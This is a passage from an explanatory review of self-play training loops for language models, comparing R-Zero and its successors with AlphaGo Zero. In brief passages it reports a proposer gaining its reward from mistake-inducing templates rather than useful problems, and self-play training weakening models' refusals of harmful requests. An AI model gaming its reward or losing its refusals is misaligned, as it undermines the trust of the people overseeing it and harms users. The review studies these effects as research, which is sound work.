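R-Quest beat R-Zero's best score in all ten rounds and reached its highest score, 51.92, in round ten. Outside mathematics, its best average on two programming benchmarks was 62.69, compared with 59.27 for R-Zero and 58.79 for the base model. On OctoThinker-3B, the Llama-based model, R-Quest raised the mathematics score from 24.90 to 30.69, while R-Zero raised it to 28.25.

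GPT-5.6 Sol judged 88.0% of R-Quest's problems valid in round one and between 94.5% and 97.5% in rounds four to ten. This is strong evidence that the check changed what the proposer wrote. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the labels that taught the solver what counts as invalid, so this measurement cannot detect mistakes about validity that the solver and GPT-5.6 Sol share.

The check also throws away good problems. By round ten, the solver rejected 86.36% of the invalid problems in a test set that the loop never trained on. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid problems, was 72.93%, so it accepted only 59.5% of the valid ones. The test used one answer per problem, while the loop uses a vote of nine, so the loop may reject fewer valid problems. Still, the result suggests that a loop can work even if it rejects many good problems, as long as it keeps out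 the bad ones.

#### Removing one check at a time

Li, Huang and colleagues repeated the 4B experiment, removing a different part each time. The table shows each run's best mathematics score in the first five rounds and what happened over ten rounds.

| Version | Best score, rounds 1–5 | Over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Quest | 51.64 | rises slightly, to 51.92 |
| No novelty check | 51.02 | mild decline, stays above the base model |
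| No validity check | 50.27 | late collapse |
| Neither (R-Zero) | 49.10 | 34.60 in round ten |

The best and worst versions differ by about 2.5 points in the first five rounds, and the large differences appear only later. After five rounds, the novelty check alone would therefore have looked like a reasonable remedy, but in the longer run it only postponed the collapse. R-Diverse controls repetition without checking validity and ran for only five rounds, so its scores were still rising when it ended but could have fallen soon afterwards. Nobody has published a longer run.

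These results also suggest that a loop can last without a memory of earlier problems, although removing memory lowered R-Diverse's score by three points. R-Quest compares each problem only with others in the same batch, so its proposer could repeat the previous round's problems without penalty, yet the loop lasted ten rounds. Perhaps enough variety within each batch leaves little room for repeats, or perhaps some repetition is harmless when the problems are valid.

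The solver's ability to judge problems probably has to grow during the loop. With a validity judge frozen at its starting level, R-Quest's best mathematics score was 49.93, slightly lower than with no validity check. The frozen judge helped on programming and general reasoning, though the differences are small. The novelty judge also stays frozen throughout, but it seems to work well enough. Apparently, a 4B base model can recognize two versions of the same exercise but has more trouble finding the flaw in a problem.

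The stricter novelty check that lowered R-Quest's scores compared each problem with 16 others instead of eight. If a type makes up 20% of the problems, this cuts the chance that a problem of that type passes from 16.8% to 2.8%.

In every round, R-Quest takes 10% of the solver's training data from the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled, which complicates the comparison. The valid problems have reliable answers, so they could steady the solver regardless of the validity check, by rewarding correct answers that the majority vote would have penalized. Li, Huang and colleagues did not test this replay separately.

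### Other ways to keep the proposer varied

Three other changes to R-Zero target repetition. OCNR, from Lee and colleagues (2026), adds a detector that works on the solver's internal activity. According to Li, Huang and colleagues, the detector learns to distinguish problems the solver has trained on from problems held out of its training, and the proposer earns a bonus for novelty. Producing both sets takes twice as many candidate problems. When Li, Huang and colleagues reconstructed OCNR, its best 4B score in five rounds was 49.57, half a point above R-Zero's. On OctoThinker-3B it scored 28.12, slightly below R-Zero. They report only OCNR's best round, so we can't tell whether its score fell afterwards.

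*Vocabulary Dropout* blocks a random share of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch, sparing only the tokens needed for formatting. This keeps the proposer from settling on one template, because some of the template's words are likely to be blocked in the next batch. The paper also tried sampling at a higher temperature, the simplest way to get more variety, but at 1.5 or more the proposer could no longer fill a batch with usable problems.

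This evaluation is more careful than most, because each score is the average of three runs, measured after the fifth and last round instead of at the best one. With a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, the 8B model averaged 43.8, compared with 39.4 for the ordinary loop and 38.9 for the untrained model. Blocking a quarter hurt the 4B model, and blocking 15% made a negligible difference (39.3, compared with 38.3 for the ordinary loop).

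The method helped most with the 8B model, which had gained almost nothing from the ordinary loop. After five rounds of that loop, the 8B model was within a point of its base, while the 4B model was about eight points above its own. Li, He and colleagues found the reverse order, but their loop was different. In *Vocabulary Dropout*, the solver trains on the answer the proposer wrote, not on a majority vote, which may change which models fail first.

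GPT-4.1-mini independently solved the last round's training problems to check their labels. In the ordinary 8B loop, 163 of 510 problems (32%) had the right label, compared with 325 of 1,408 (23%) with dropout. The solver still did better with the dropout set, probably because it contained twice as many correctly labelled problems and a wider variety of them. Dropout also raised the share of proposals within the difficulty limits from 6.4% to 17.6%. For this model, a shortage of useful problems seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the error rate.

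Mishra steers the proposer with a map of mathematics. His system, Prism, uses the 128 topic clusters that he built from human-written competition problems, and it counts how often the proposer visits each one, across rounds as well as within them. A problem's difficulty reward is multiplied by a factor that depends on its cluster:

1 + 5e^(−n/m)

Here n is the cluster's recent count and m is the average count. The factor is 6 for an unused cluster, about 2.8 for one with an average count, and about 1.03 for one with five times the average. Because the factor multiplies the difficulty reward, a problem with no difficulty reward gets no bonus for being rare.

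After four rounds, Prism's problems fell into 107 of the 128 clusters, compared with 65 for R-Zero, and the ten fullest clusters held 42.4% of its problems, against 79.5% for R-Zero. Prism averaged 52.52 on the seven benchmarks, and R-Zero averaged 49.93. Part of the gain may come from a change to the difficulty reward rather than from the variety of problems. Prism's reward peaks when 75% of the solver's answers agree, not 50%, which should make the labels more reliable. Mishra did not test that change separately.

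His test of the bonus's strength is also weak evidence. When the weight in the formula, normally 5, was set to 1, 3, 5 and 8, the scores on MATH-500 were 78.32, 79.80, 81.02 and 78.80. R-Zero, which has no bonus, scored 79.60, so the weakest and strongest bonuses both did worse than none. But one pass through 500 problems can't produce a score of 81.02%, because each problem is worth 0.2 points, and Mishra does not describe averaging several passes. The pattern agrees with R-Quest's experience that too much pressure for novelty does harm, but it adds little support.

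### Populations of proposers and solvers

In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) started from Absolute Zero, in which one model writes and solves the problems and Python supplies the answers. In their single-model run, the solve rate climbed and then levelled off within 200 steps. They conclude that the model had learned to write problems it could reliably solve, which made the practice too easy. Wrong labels or impossible tasks would not explain the plateau, since every accepted program has a definite output.

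PopuLoRA replaces the single model with four proposers and four solvers. Each is a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights attached to a large model whose own weights stay frozen, so all eight can share one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Each proposer earns Absolute Zero's usual reward, based on the solve rate of the solver it faces. PopuLoRA rates every member's skill and tends to pair closely matched proposers and solvers. Every ten steps, it replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each group with altered copies or mixtures of the best members.

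Solve rates in the population rose and fell instead of levelling off, which is consistent with proposers repeatedly finding harder problems and solvers catching up. After 200 steps, the population averaged 27.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competitive-programming problems, compared with 17.3 for the single model. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 38.2, compared with 34.1. Even the weakest adapter beat the single model overall.

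The population started from the same weights as the single model and got further, which is evidence that exhausted ability was not the main reason the single model plateaued. But the population had the advantage of several times more computation, because each adapter received as much as the single model. The experiment also ran for only 200 steps, compared with Absolute Zero's original 500, so it is better evidence of how to avoid an early plateau than of how long the gains last.

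### What enters from outside

The remaining methods rely more openly on outside information. R-Few, which Yu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, puts a few human-labelled examples in the proposer's prompt. Mishra credits it with delaying the plateau but argues that it biases the problems towards the topics people chose. SPICE, from October 2025, bases its questions and answers on a document collection, which limits both what the model practises and how wrong its labels can be. In VHG, which Lai and colleagues introduced in May 2026, GPT-5.4 checks the mathematics problems during self-play, according to Li, Huang and colleagues.

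Outside information has not clearly raised the peak. Mishra compares published scores for R-Few and SPICE, both trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, with those of his own R-Zero baseline. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, two versions of R-Few score 48.6 and 49.1, SPICE scores 50.6, and the R-Zero baseline scores 49.9. SPICE's small lead over R-Zero comes entirely from AIME 2025. The scores come from different papers and set-ups, so differences of a point or so mean little, and they would not show a benefit that appears only in later rounds.

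| Method | Information from outside the trained model | When it enters |
|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse | a coding model and a code-embedding model | every round |
| R-Quest | GPT-5.6 Sol's labels and answers for 1,943 problems, some reviewed by people | before round one, then 10% of the solver's data every round |
| Prism | about 12,500 human-written problems and a text-embedding model | every round |
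| R-Few | human-labelled examples | whenever the proposer writes |
| SPICE | documents | whenever the proposer writes |
| VHG | GPT-5.4 as a checker | during self-play |
| PopuLoRA | a Python interpreter | every step |
| OCNR | none | |
| Vocabulary Dropout | none | |

The amount of outside help varies. R-Diverse's coding model gives the solver no feedback on whether its answers are right, and affects training only through the penalty for repetition. Prism uses the human-written problems, without their answers, to divide up the subject. R-Quest needs much less outside help per round than VHG because GPT-5.6 Sol is used before the loop starts, but its labels are reused in the replayed data. For OctoThinker-3B, the replayed problems were also written by a different model, because Li, Huang and colleagues had collected them from a Qwen run.

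Of the loops that use no outside information in training, Vocabulary Dropout has the best evidence of lasting gains. After five rounds, the 8B model was still almost five points above its base, averaged over three runs, so not every closed loop loses its gains by round five. Only R-Quest is known to have held its gains for ten rounds. It stayed above its base for that long even without the novelty check, but both versions began with outside information in the form of GPT-5.6 Sol's labels.

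Every system in the table also depended on human choices made using benchmarks. Mishra compared bonus weights on MATH-500, which also appears in his main results, and Li, Huang and colleagues compared eight novelty checks with 16 on their mathematics benchmarks. People also wrote the prompts that define a good problem for the proposer. None of this puts correct answers into the solver's training, but anyone building such a loop for a subject without benchmarks would have to make these choices without that help.

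### Ten rounds

R-Quest ran for ten rounds, compared with R-Zero's three, but its solver trained for only 15 steps per round, or 150 steps in total after the initial preparation. There was only one ten-round run, on a 4B model. Neither the 3B model nor any model larger than 4B went beyond five rounds.

Most of R-Quest's gain came early. Its score rose above 49.10 in round one, more than half of the way from the base score to the final one, and reached 51.64 by the end of round five. The next five rounds added 0.28 points, well within the noise. R-Quest therefore prevented the decline and the collapse but not the plateau. Its final score is 5.75 points above its base and less than three points above plain R-Zero's best. It used nine extra solver answers for every candidate problem and a round of labelling by a much stronger model.

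The published tests of R-Diverse, R-Quest, Vocabulary Dropout and Prism cover mathematics and, in some cases, programming or general knowledge, but not whether the trained models still refuse harmful requests. Most of these runs began from base models, which have little safety training to lose, so a useful test would have to start from a model that already refuses such requests. R-Quest's solver learns to reject flawed mathematics problems, but nobody has checked whether this training also makes it refuse harmful requests or reasonable ones. This matters more as loops last longer, because refusals in the Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL runs fell while the models were still getting better at reasoning.

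## What self-play in Go has that language-model loops lack

R-Quest kept its gains for ten rounds, but it ended less than six points above its base model, with nearly all of the gain in the first five rounds. Self-play has gone much further in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, practised only against itself and, after 40 days, was stronger than every earlier Go program. Zhao and colleagues liken Absolute Zero to AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, because neither system learns from human examples. It isn't obvious why self-play can take a Go program from random moves to beyond the best human players but should stall in a language model after a few rounds.

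### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 board, and the player who controls more of it at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each move (p) and a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the winner (v). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero improves this network by combining it with a search.

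Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play. At each step it picks the move with the highest score, which is the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves that the network considers likely and that few simulations have tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position once, and the program updates the averages along the line. The program then chooses its move with probabilities based on how many simulations visited each one.

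Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3. Early simulations mostly try A, but they keep reaching positions that the network rates as losing, so A's average falls and later simulations turn to B. After 1,600 simulations, A might have 200 visits, B 1,300 and the other moves 100. The search then gives B a probability of 0.81, up from the network's 0.3.

The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner. Each position then becomes a training example with two targets: the search's move probabilities, π, and the result, z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

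(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong winner. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search, and the third discourages large weights. In the example, training moves the network's probability for B from 0.3 towards 0.81, so the next search starts from a better guess.

The best version of the network so far generated the training games. A new version replaced it only after beating it in more than 55% of 400 games, which an equally strong version would do only about 2% of the time. Training drew positions from the latest 500,000 games, or 20 batches of 25,000, so the network did not learn only from its most recent play.

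AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Silver and colleagues report that learning was smooth, without the oscillation and forgetting that earlier research on self-play had suggested.

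*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* gives no date at which AlphaGo Zero's strength curve flattened, but published milestones allow a rough estimate. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and the final AlphaGo Zero 5,185. AlphaGo Zero passed Master after 21 days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. It took about 20 days to gain the 1,100 points between Lee and Master, and the last 19 days added only about 330. This estimate mixes ratings from the two runs, but it suggests that progress slowed to less than a third of its earlier pace without stopping.

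*AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement by Silver and Hassabis (2017), attributes the program's sustained improvement to feedback between play and training. Each iteration makes the program slightly stronger, so it plays better games, which then train a more accurate network. R-Zero is designed to create similar feedback, with a proposer in place of the opponent.

### Six possible reasons

Six features of AlphaGo Zero could explain why its feedback lasted. Language-model systems that share some of these features offer a way to test those explanations. SPIRAL plays games with fixed rules, and Absolute Zero checks answers with Python. Three other systems work on formal proof, where software checks every step. Minimo, by Gabriel Poesia and colleagues (2024), starts from the axioms of a small area of mathematics, then writes conjectures and tries to prove them. STP, by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma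 (2025), also writes conjectures and tries to prove them, using a larger model and the formal languages Lean and Isabelle. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proves statements in Lean, most of which derive from problems that people wrote.

| Feature | In AlphaGo Zero | In R-Zero | Other systems that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact judge | the rules score each game | a vote among the solver's answers | Absolute Zero, SPIRAL, Minimo, STP, AlphaProof |
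| An evenly matched opponent | the program plays itself | the proposer aims to split the solver's answers | SPIRAL |
| Search that produces better targets | 1,600 simulations per move | ten answers and a vote | Minimo, AlphaProof |
| Problems that are always valid | any position that legal play reaches | many problems have no definite answer | SPIRAL, Minimo, and almost always Absolute Zero |
| A very large amount of practice | 4.9 to 29 million games | 8,000 candidate problems per round | AlphaProof |
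| Success measured on the practised task | winning at Go | benchmarks that people wrote | STP, in part |

### An exact judge

Absolute Zero's labels come from running code, and nobody has reported an Absolute Zero run that lost its gains as R-Zero did. But its 3B model levelled off, and so did the 7B model that Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained for comparison with PopuLoRA. So exact checking may prevent collapse, but models trained with it can still plateau.

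The reason is probably that Python can check whether an answer is correct but not whether a task is worth learning from. It can reliably check the answer for a program that returns its input unchanged, but the solver learns nothing from that task. In Go, the scoring rule does both, because it determines who won and winning is what the program is supposed to learn.

Formal proof offers a stricter test, since Lean accepts only complete and correct proofs. Dong and Ma observe that the usual method, which alternates between writing proofs and training on the correct ones, soon plateaus because the model finds too few new proofs. STP adds a proposer that trains on conjectures the prover can barely prove. The resulting model proved more than a quarter of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of problems translated into Lean. That was about twice the previous best share. Self-made problems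 helped a model past a plateau when proofs could be checked exactly, but STP also practised on the LeanWorkbook statements, so part of its practice relied on outside information.

### An evenly matched opponent

Because AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, its opponent gets stronger whenever it does. R-Zero is designed to keep problems similarly matched to the solver's ability by rewarding those on which half of the solver's answers agree. *Vocabulary Dropout* explains why the two differ. An opponent in a game can stay challenging only by playing better, so a hard position usually demands good strategy. A proposer of word problems can earn its reward from a template that reliably causes mistakes, without having learned what makes a question hard.

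SPIRAL tests the premise more directly because both players are the same language model and the rules of the game score them. Liu, Yu and colleagues compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite:

| Training step | Wins against Gemini, after training against it | Wins against its own version from 16 steps earlier, in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
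| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0 to 44.5, more than training against a fixed opponent did. Training against Gemini helped at first, then levelled off once the model had found weaknesses to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues interpret the model's steady win rate of about 50% against its earlier self as a sign of continued learning, but this is weak evidence because a model that had stopped learning would also win half those games. Ignoring draws, the model's lead over its earlier version fell from about 16 Elo points at step 16 to 6 at step 384, which looks more like a slowdown.

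SPIRAL reports in its limitations section that gains began to plateau after extended training, and it predicts diminishing returns from longer runs. The choice of games may be part of the reason. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw, and three-card Kuhn poker has a known optimal strategy. An improving opponent can't provide new challenges for long in games this simple. The negotiation game is less limited, but SPIRAL's experiments do not show which game stopped providing new challenges first.

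Fixed rules and a matched opponent did not make the training stable either. SPIRAL normally subtracts the average reward for each side of each game. When Liu, Yu and colleagues removed this correction but kept the same kind of judge and opponents, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning. The traces shrank from about 2,000 characters to nearly none, and mathematics scores fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150.

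### Search that improves on the network

AlphaGo Zero plays far better with search than without it. With five seconds per move, the program has an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, has a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. Taken literally, these ratings mean that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Search therefore gives the network a target in each position that is well beyond its unaided ability.

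AlphaGo Zero's search can promote a move that the network rates as unlikely, because it examines the positions that would follow. To make sure the search tries such moves, the program mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the current position, giving the noise a quarter of the weight. The search can still reject the moves that turn out badly. R-Zero's nearest equivalent is a vote among the solver's answers, which produces better targets than a single attempt but only picks the answer the solver already gives most often.

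*Vocabulary Dropout* lacks this safeguard. It randomly blocks words, which plays a similar role to the noise by forcing the proposer to try unfamiliar wording. But no search discards the poor problems that result, and heavy blocking made the 4B solver worse.

AlphaGo Zero's search relies on its network's estimates of who is winning, so a wrong estimate can make it favor bad moves. The results of games correct these errors. If the network overrates a kind of position and keeps losing from it, training lowers its estimate, and later searches avoid such positions. R-Zero has no equivalent correction, because each new vote comes from a solver already trained on the previous one.

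Minimo combines search with problems it generates itself. One model writes conjectures, which are well formed by construction, and guides the search for proofs. Poesia and colleagues found that the model improved at both tasks, starting from random weights. They tested it only on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, over a handful of rounds. The results show that such a loop can start from axioms, but not how long it can continue.

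AlphaProof is closer to AlphaGo Zero in scale. Its network suggests proof steps, a tree search explores them, Lean checks the result, and the network trains on the proofs it finds. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and, together with a geometry system, reached silver-medal standard. It practised mainly on tens of millions of Lean statements that software had translated from about a million human-written problems. For the hardest problems, it also generated variants and practised on them, sometimes for days. This resembles self-play, but it starts from a problem that people chose. AlphaProof therefore strongly supports combining search with an exact checker, but it is weak evidence that a model can keep supplying itself with useful problems.

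### Valid positions and millions of games

Any position that AlphaGo Zero reaches by legal play has a definite set of legal moves and a definite best result, so the program doesn't need to check whether the position is a valid problem. Language loops can get the same guarantee by building problems under strict rules, as Minimo does, or come close by running them, as Absolute Zero does. R-Quest's check for invalid problems prevented a collapse but not a plateau, so valid problems are important but not enough.

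AlphaGo Zero also resigns games that look lost, to avoid spending time on positions it can no longer learn from. It plays 10% of games to the end regardless, to measure how often it would have resigned a game it could have won, and adjusts its resignation threshold to keep that figure below 5%. R-Zero discards problems on which the solver's answers mostly agree, without checking whether the agreed answer is right. A similar check would need a judge other than the solver.

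Training positions in Go self-play vary partly because of the game and partly because of the algorithm's design. One game provides a long series of different positions. AlphaGo Zero also chooses its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often the search visited them, so that games open in different ways. After that, it plays the most visited move. In contrast, R-Zero's proposer starts every problem from the same prompt.

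Self-play in Go has run at a much larger scale than language-model self-play. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run made 700,000 updates of 2,048 positions each, so it drew about 1.4 billion training examples. R-Zero's solver trains for 45 steps over the three rounds behind its main results, and SPIRAL trains for 400 steps of 128 samples. The totals aren't directly comparable, since AlphaGo Zero learned Go from nothing and a language model starts with what it learned in pretraining. Even so, the gap makes it risky to conclude from short experiments that language-model self-play has reached its limit.

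Quantity alone doesn't convincingly explain the difference. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the previous version of AlphaGo played 30 million training games over several months, about six times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in the three-day run that overtook it. Silver concluded that algorithms mattered much more than computation or data. The language results also suggest that quantity isn't enough. More rounds made R-Zero worse, and SPIRAL's gains were already flattening after about 25 hours on eight high-end processors. PopuLoRA did benefit from several times more computation, but it also changed how proposers and solvers were paired. But nobody has yet run a language loop with an exact judge and reliable problems for nearly as long as AlphaGo Zero.

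### What counts as success

Researchers judged AlphaGo Zero by its strength at Go, the game it trained on, but they usually judge language-model loops on tasks other than the ones used in training. R-Zero trains on problems it generates and is tested on problems people wrote, while SPIRAL trains on poker and is tested on mathematics. These are harder standards, and AlphaGo Zero would also have looked worse if it had been tested on something other than Go.

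Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict moves from human games. It was better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting both the moves of professionals and the winners of their games. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. A benchmark of human moves would have ranked the weaker player first. Benchmarks for language models could likewise miss some abilities that self-play develops, although the mathematics tests in these experiments have right answers and do not simply reward imitation.

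SPIRAL's results in the games themselves are less impressive than its benchmark scores suggest. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the untrained 4B model won 18.7% of games on average across the three training games and three others, and the version trained on all three games won 59.5%. But an instruction-tuned model with no self-play training on these games won 57.6%, and it did much better at negotiation, winning 46.2% against the trained version's 33.2%. The untrained model won less often than random play at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. On a dice game that none of the models had trained on, its win rate rose from 0.2% to more than 97% after training on any one of the three games, probably because it learned to follow the rules and present its moves properly.

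The benchmark gains partly fit that reading. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 25,000 winning games between copies of a larger model achieved more than half of the gain from self-play, raising its average score to 39.7. A 7B model that had already trained on reasoning gained only 1.4 points from SPIRAL, from 60.4 to 61.8, and imitation training lowered its score. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that self-play develops habits that transfer to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 look for three such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, working through cases appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, but calculating expected values appeared in 78% of the games and only 28% of the solutions. The shared habits are consistent with transfer, but they don't establish that the games caused them.

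Absolute Zero trains its models only on programs, yet its coder models improved far more in mathematics than in writing code. The 14B model gained 22.8 points in mathematics and 3.6 in code. Before this training, it scored 20.2 in mathematics, lower than the 7B model's 23.9. A larger model from the same family probably wasn't worse at mathematics, so part of the 14B model's gain may come from learning to show ability it already had but the first test missed.

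| System | Length of training | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | strength at Go | still rising, but more slowly |
| Absolute Zero, 7B and 14B | 500 steps | predicting program inputs and outputs | still rising after 200 steps |
| Absolute Zero, 3B | 500 steps | the same | levelled off |
| SPIRAL, 4B | 400 steps | eight reasoning benchmarks | 34.0 to 44.5, gains flattening |
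| Minimo | a handful of rounds | its own conjectures and some human theorems | improved |
| STP | repeated rounds in Lean | LeanWorkbook statements proved | about double the previous best |

None of the language systems in the table has all six features. Those with an exact judge did not collapse in their published runs, except in the SPIRAL test that left out the correction for each side. This fits the view that reliable answers and valid problems keep a loop from getting worse. The cause of continued improvement is less certain, because the systems closest to AlphaGo Zero differ from one another in model size, subject and amount of human material.

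### Is Go open-ended?

The comparison with Go assumes that AlphaGo Zero is an example of endless self-improvement. A 2024 position paper by Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, defines this idea more carefully. Its definition uses an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as game strategies or mathematical problems, and tries to predict later ones. The series is novel if later items become less predictable to an observer whose knowledge stays fixed. It is learnable if seeing more of the series makes later items easier to predict. A system is open-ended, for that observer, if its output is both novel and learnable.

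Random digits are not learnable, because seeing a million of them doesn't help anyone guess the next. If a proposer changes only the numbers in one template, its output is learnable but not novel. Hughes and colleagues treat AlphaGo as open-ended in a narrow domain because its strategies surprised strong players, who could then learn from them. For example, after 10 hours of training AlphaGo Zero favoured a weak corner move, and at 47 hours it favoured a sequence that professionals also play often. It later discovered and came to prefer a previously unknown variation of that sequence.

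However, Go is a fixed game. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which allows at most about 10¹⁷² arrangements, and AlphaGo Zero ends its games after at most 722 moves. There is therefore a best way to play, and a program that found it would produce nothing new. No person will ever know that best way to play, so Go can look open-ended for a very long time, although the slowing Elo curve is a sign that it is not.

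R-Zero soon fails both halves of the definition. Its proposer kept repeating the same few exercises, so the output was not very novel, and many of the problems had wrong labels or no answer, which left the solver less to learn. Although mathematics still contained plenty of useful material, the loop ran short of it and plateaued after a few rounds.

### Cycles and odd play

Self-play also assumes that a player who beats the current best player is better in general. This assumption fails in rock–paper–scissors. Suppose a program always plays rock. A version that always plays paper beats it, a version that always plays scissors beats that one, and the next version plays rock again. Each new version would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test, but the program would be back where it started.

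In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind proved that any game of the kind they studied can be split into a transitive part, in which players can be ranked by strength, and a cyclic part, in which strategies beat one another in a cycle. Self-play makes progress in the transitive part but can repeat the same strategies forever in the cyclic part. In Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing soldiers among battlefields, they got better results by keeping a population of players and training new ones against a mixture of them. *Vocabulary Dropout* notes that the developers of programs for the video games StarCraft and Dota also used mixtures of opponents. PopuLoRA applies a version of the idea to language models.

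SPIRAL's win rate of about 51% against its recent self is consistent with either slow improvement or cycling between strategies. Cycles are a real concern in Kuhn poker because the best strategy bluffs at random with certain frequencies, and a player who bluffs too much or too little is vulnerable to a particular counter-strategy. The model's better results against Gemini suggest that it was improving, at least early on.

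Go has cycles of who beats whom, although it seemed to be mostly a ladder of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first published in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a leading open-source program that learned mainly by self-play. They trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It did not play good Go, and amateurs easily beat an early version of it. So an amateur could beat the attacker, the attacker could beat KataGo, and KataGo could beat any human playing normally.

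The most successful attack lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, which it wrongly treats as safe until the attacker has surrounded it. The attack also works against other strong programs, and people can learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built positions that show the weakness, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker.

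KataGo had an exact judge, a matched opponent, deep search and many millions of games. It still had a weakness because two copies of the same program rarely created the positions that exposed it. A high score against similar opponents was therefore a poor guide to how it would handle unusual play. A language-model loop whose problems all come from its own proposer has the same blind spot, and its judge may share it.

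### Schaul's three conditions

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired ability if three conditions hold: its feedback is informative and aligned with what an outside observer wants, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and computing resources. He mainly considers the first two, assuming that capacity will keep growing.

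R-Zero's feedback fails the first condition. The vote is informative while the solver's answers vary, but it rewards agreement instead of correctness, and the two matched less often as the labels became less accurate. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because the rules of Go reward exactly what an outside observer wants from a strong player. Most uses of language have no such rules. Even Absolute Zero, whose rewards track correct answers very closely, weakened refusals that an observer would have wanted to keep.

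R-Zero also fails the second condition, because its range of exercises narrowed from round to round. KataGo's defeats show that this condition is hard to meet, since millions of high-quality games still left out a kind of position that any opponent could create.

The role of model capacity is harder to judge. R-Quest kept improving a model of the same size after R-Zero's had peaked, so size was not what stopped R-Zero. Capacity may well matter later, as Liu, Qi and colleagues argue, and the Go experiments offer some support. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same self-play games and got players of very different strengths. Replacing the older kind of layer with a more modern one added more than 600 Elo points, and letting one network predict both moves and winners added about 600 more.

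Schaul proposes many narrow language games to meet the first two conditions. Each game would have rules for who writes what and a score at the end, and the system would choose which games to play. Reliable scores would provide feedback, and the number of games would provide coverage. On this view, R-Zero is a single game with an unreliable score.

SPIRAL gives a first, small test of the idea. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.4 on the reasoning benchmarks after training on Kuhn poker alone and 44.5 after training on three games, so most of the gain came from Kuhn poker. The model trained only on Kuhn poker also did better on one of the two AIME sets. Training on more games had a clearer benefit in play. After the same 400 training steps, the three-game model won 59.5% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash across six kinds of game, while the best single-game model won 52.9%.

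Someone also has to supply the games. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that SPIRAL depends on well-designed games instead of human-written problems, and that the design may shape what the model learns. The rules still come from outside the model, but they take much less work to supply than thousands of labelled problems, since one set of rules can score any number of games. People had settled the rules of Go long before anyone built a program to play it, but nobody has yet written rules that score results as reliably for most of what researchers want language models to do.
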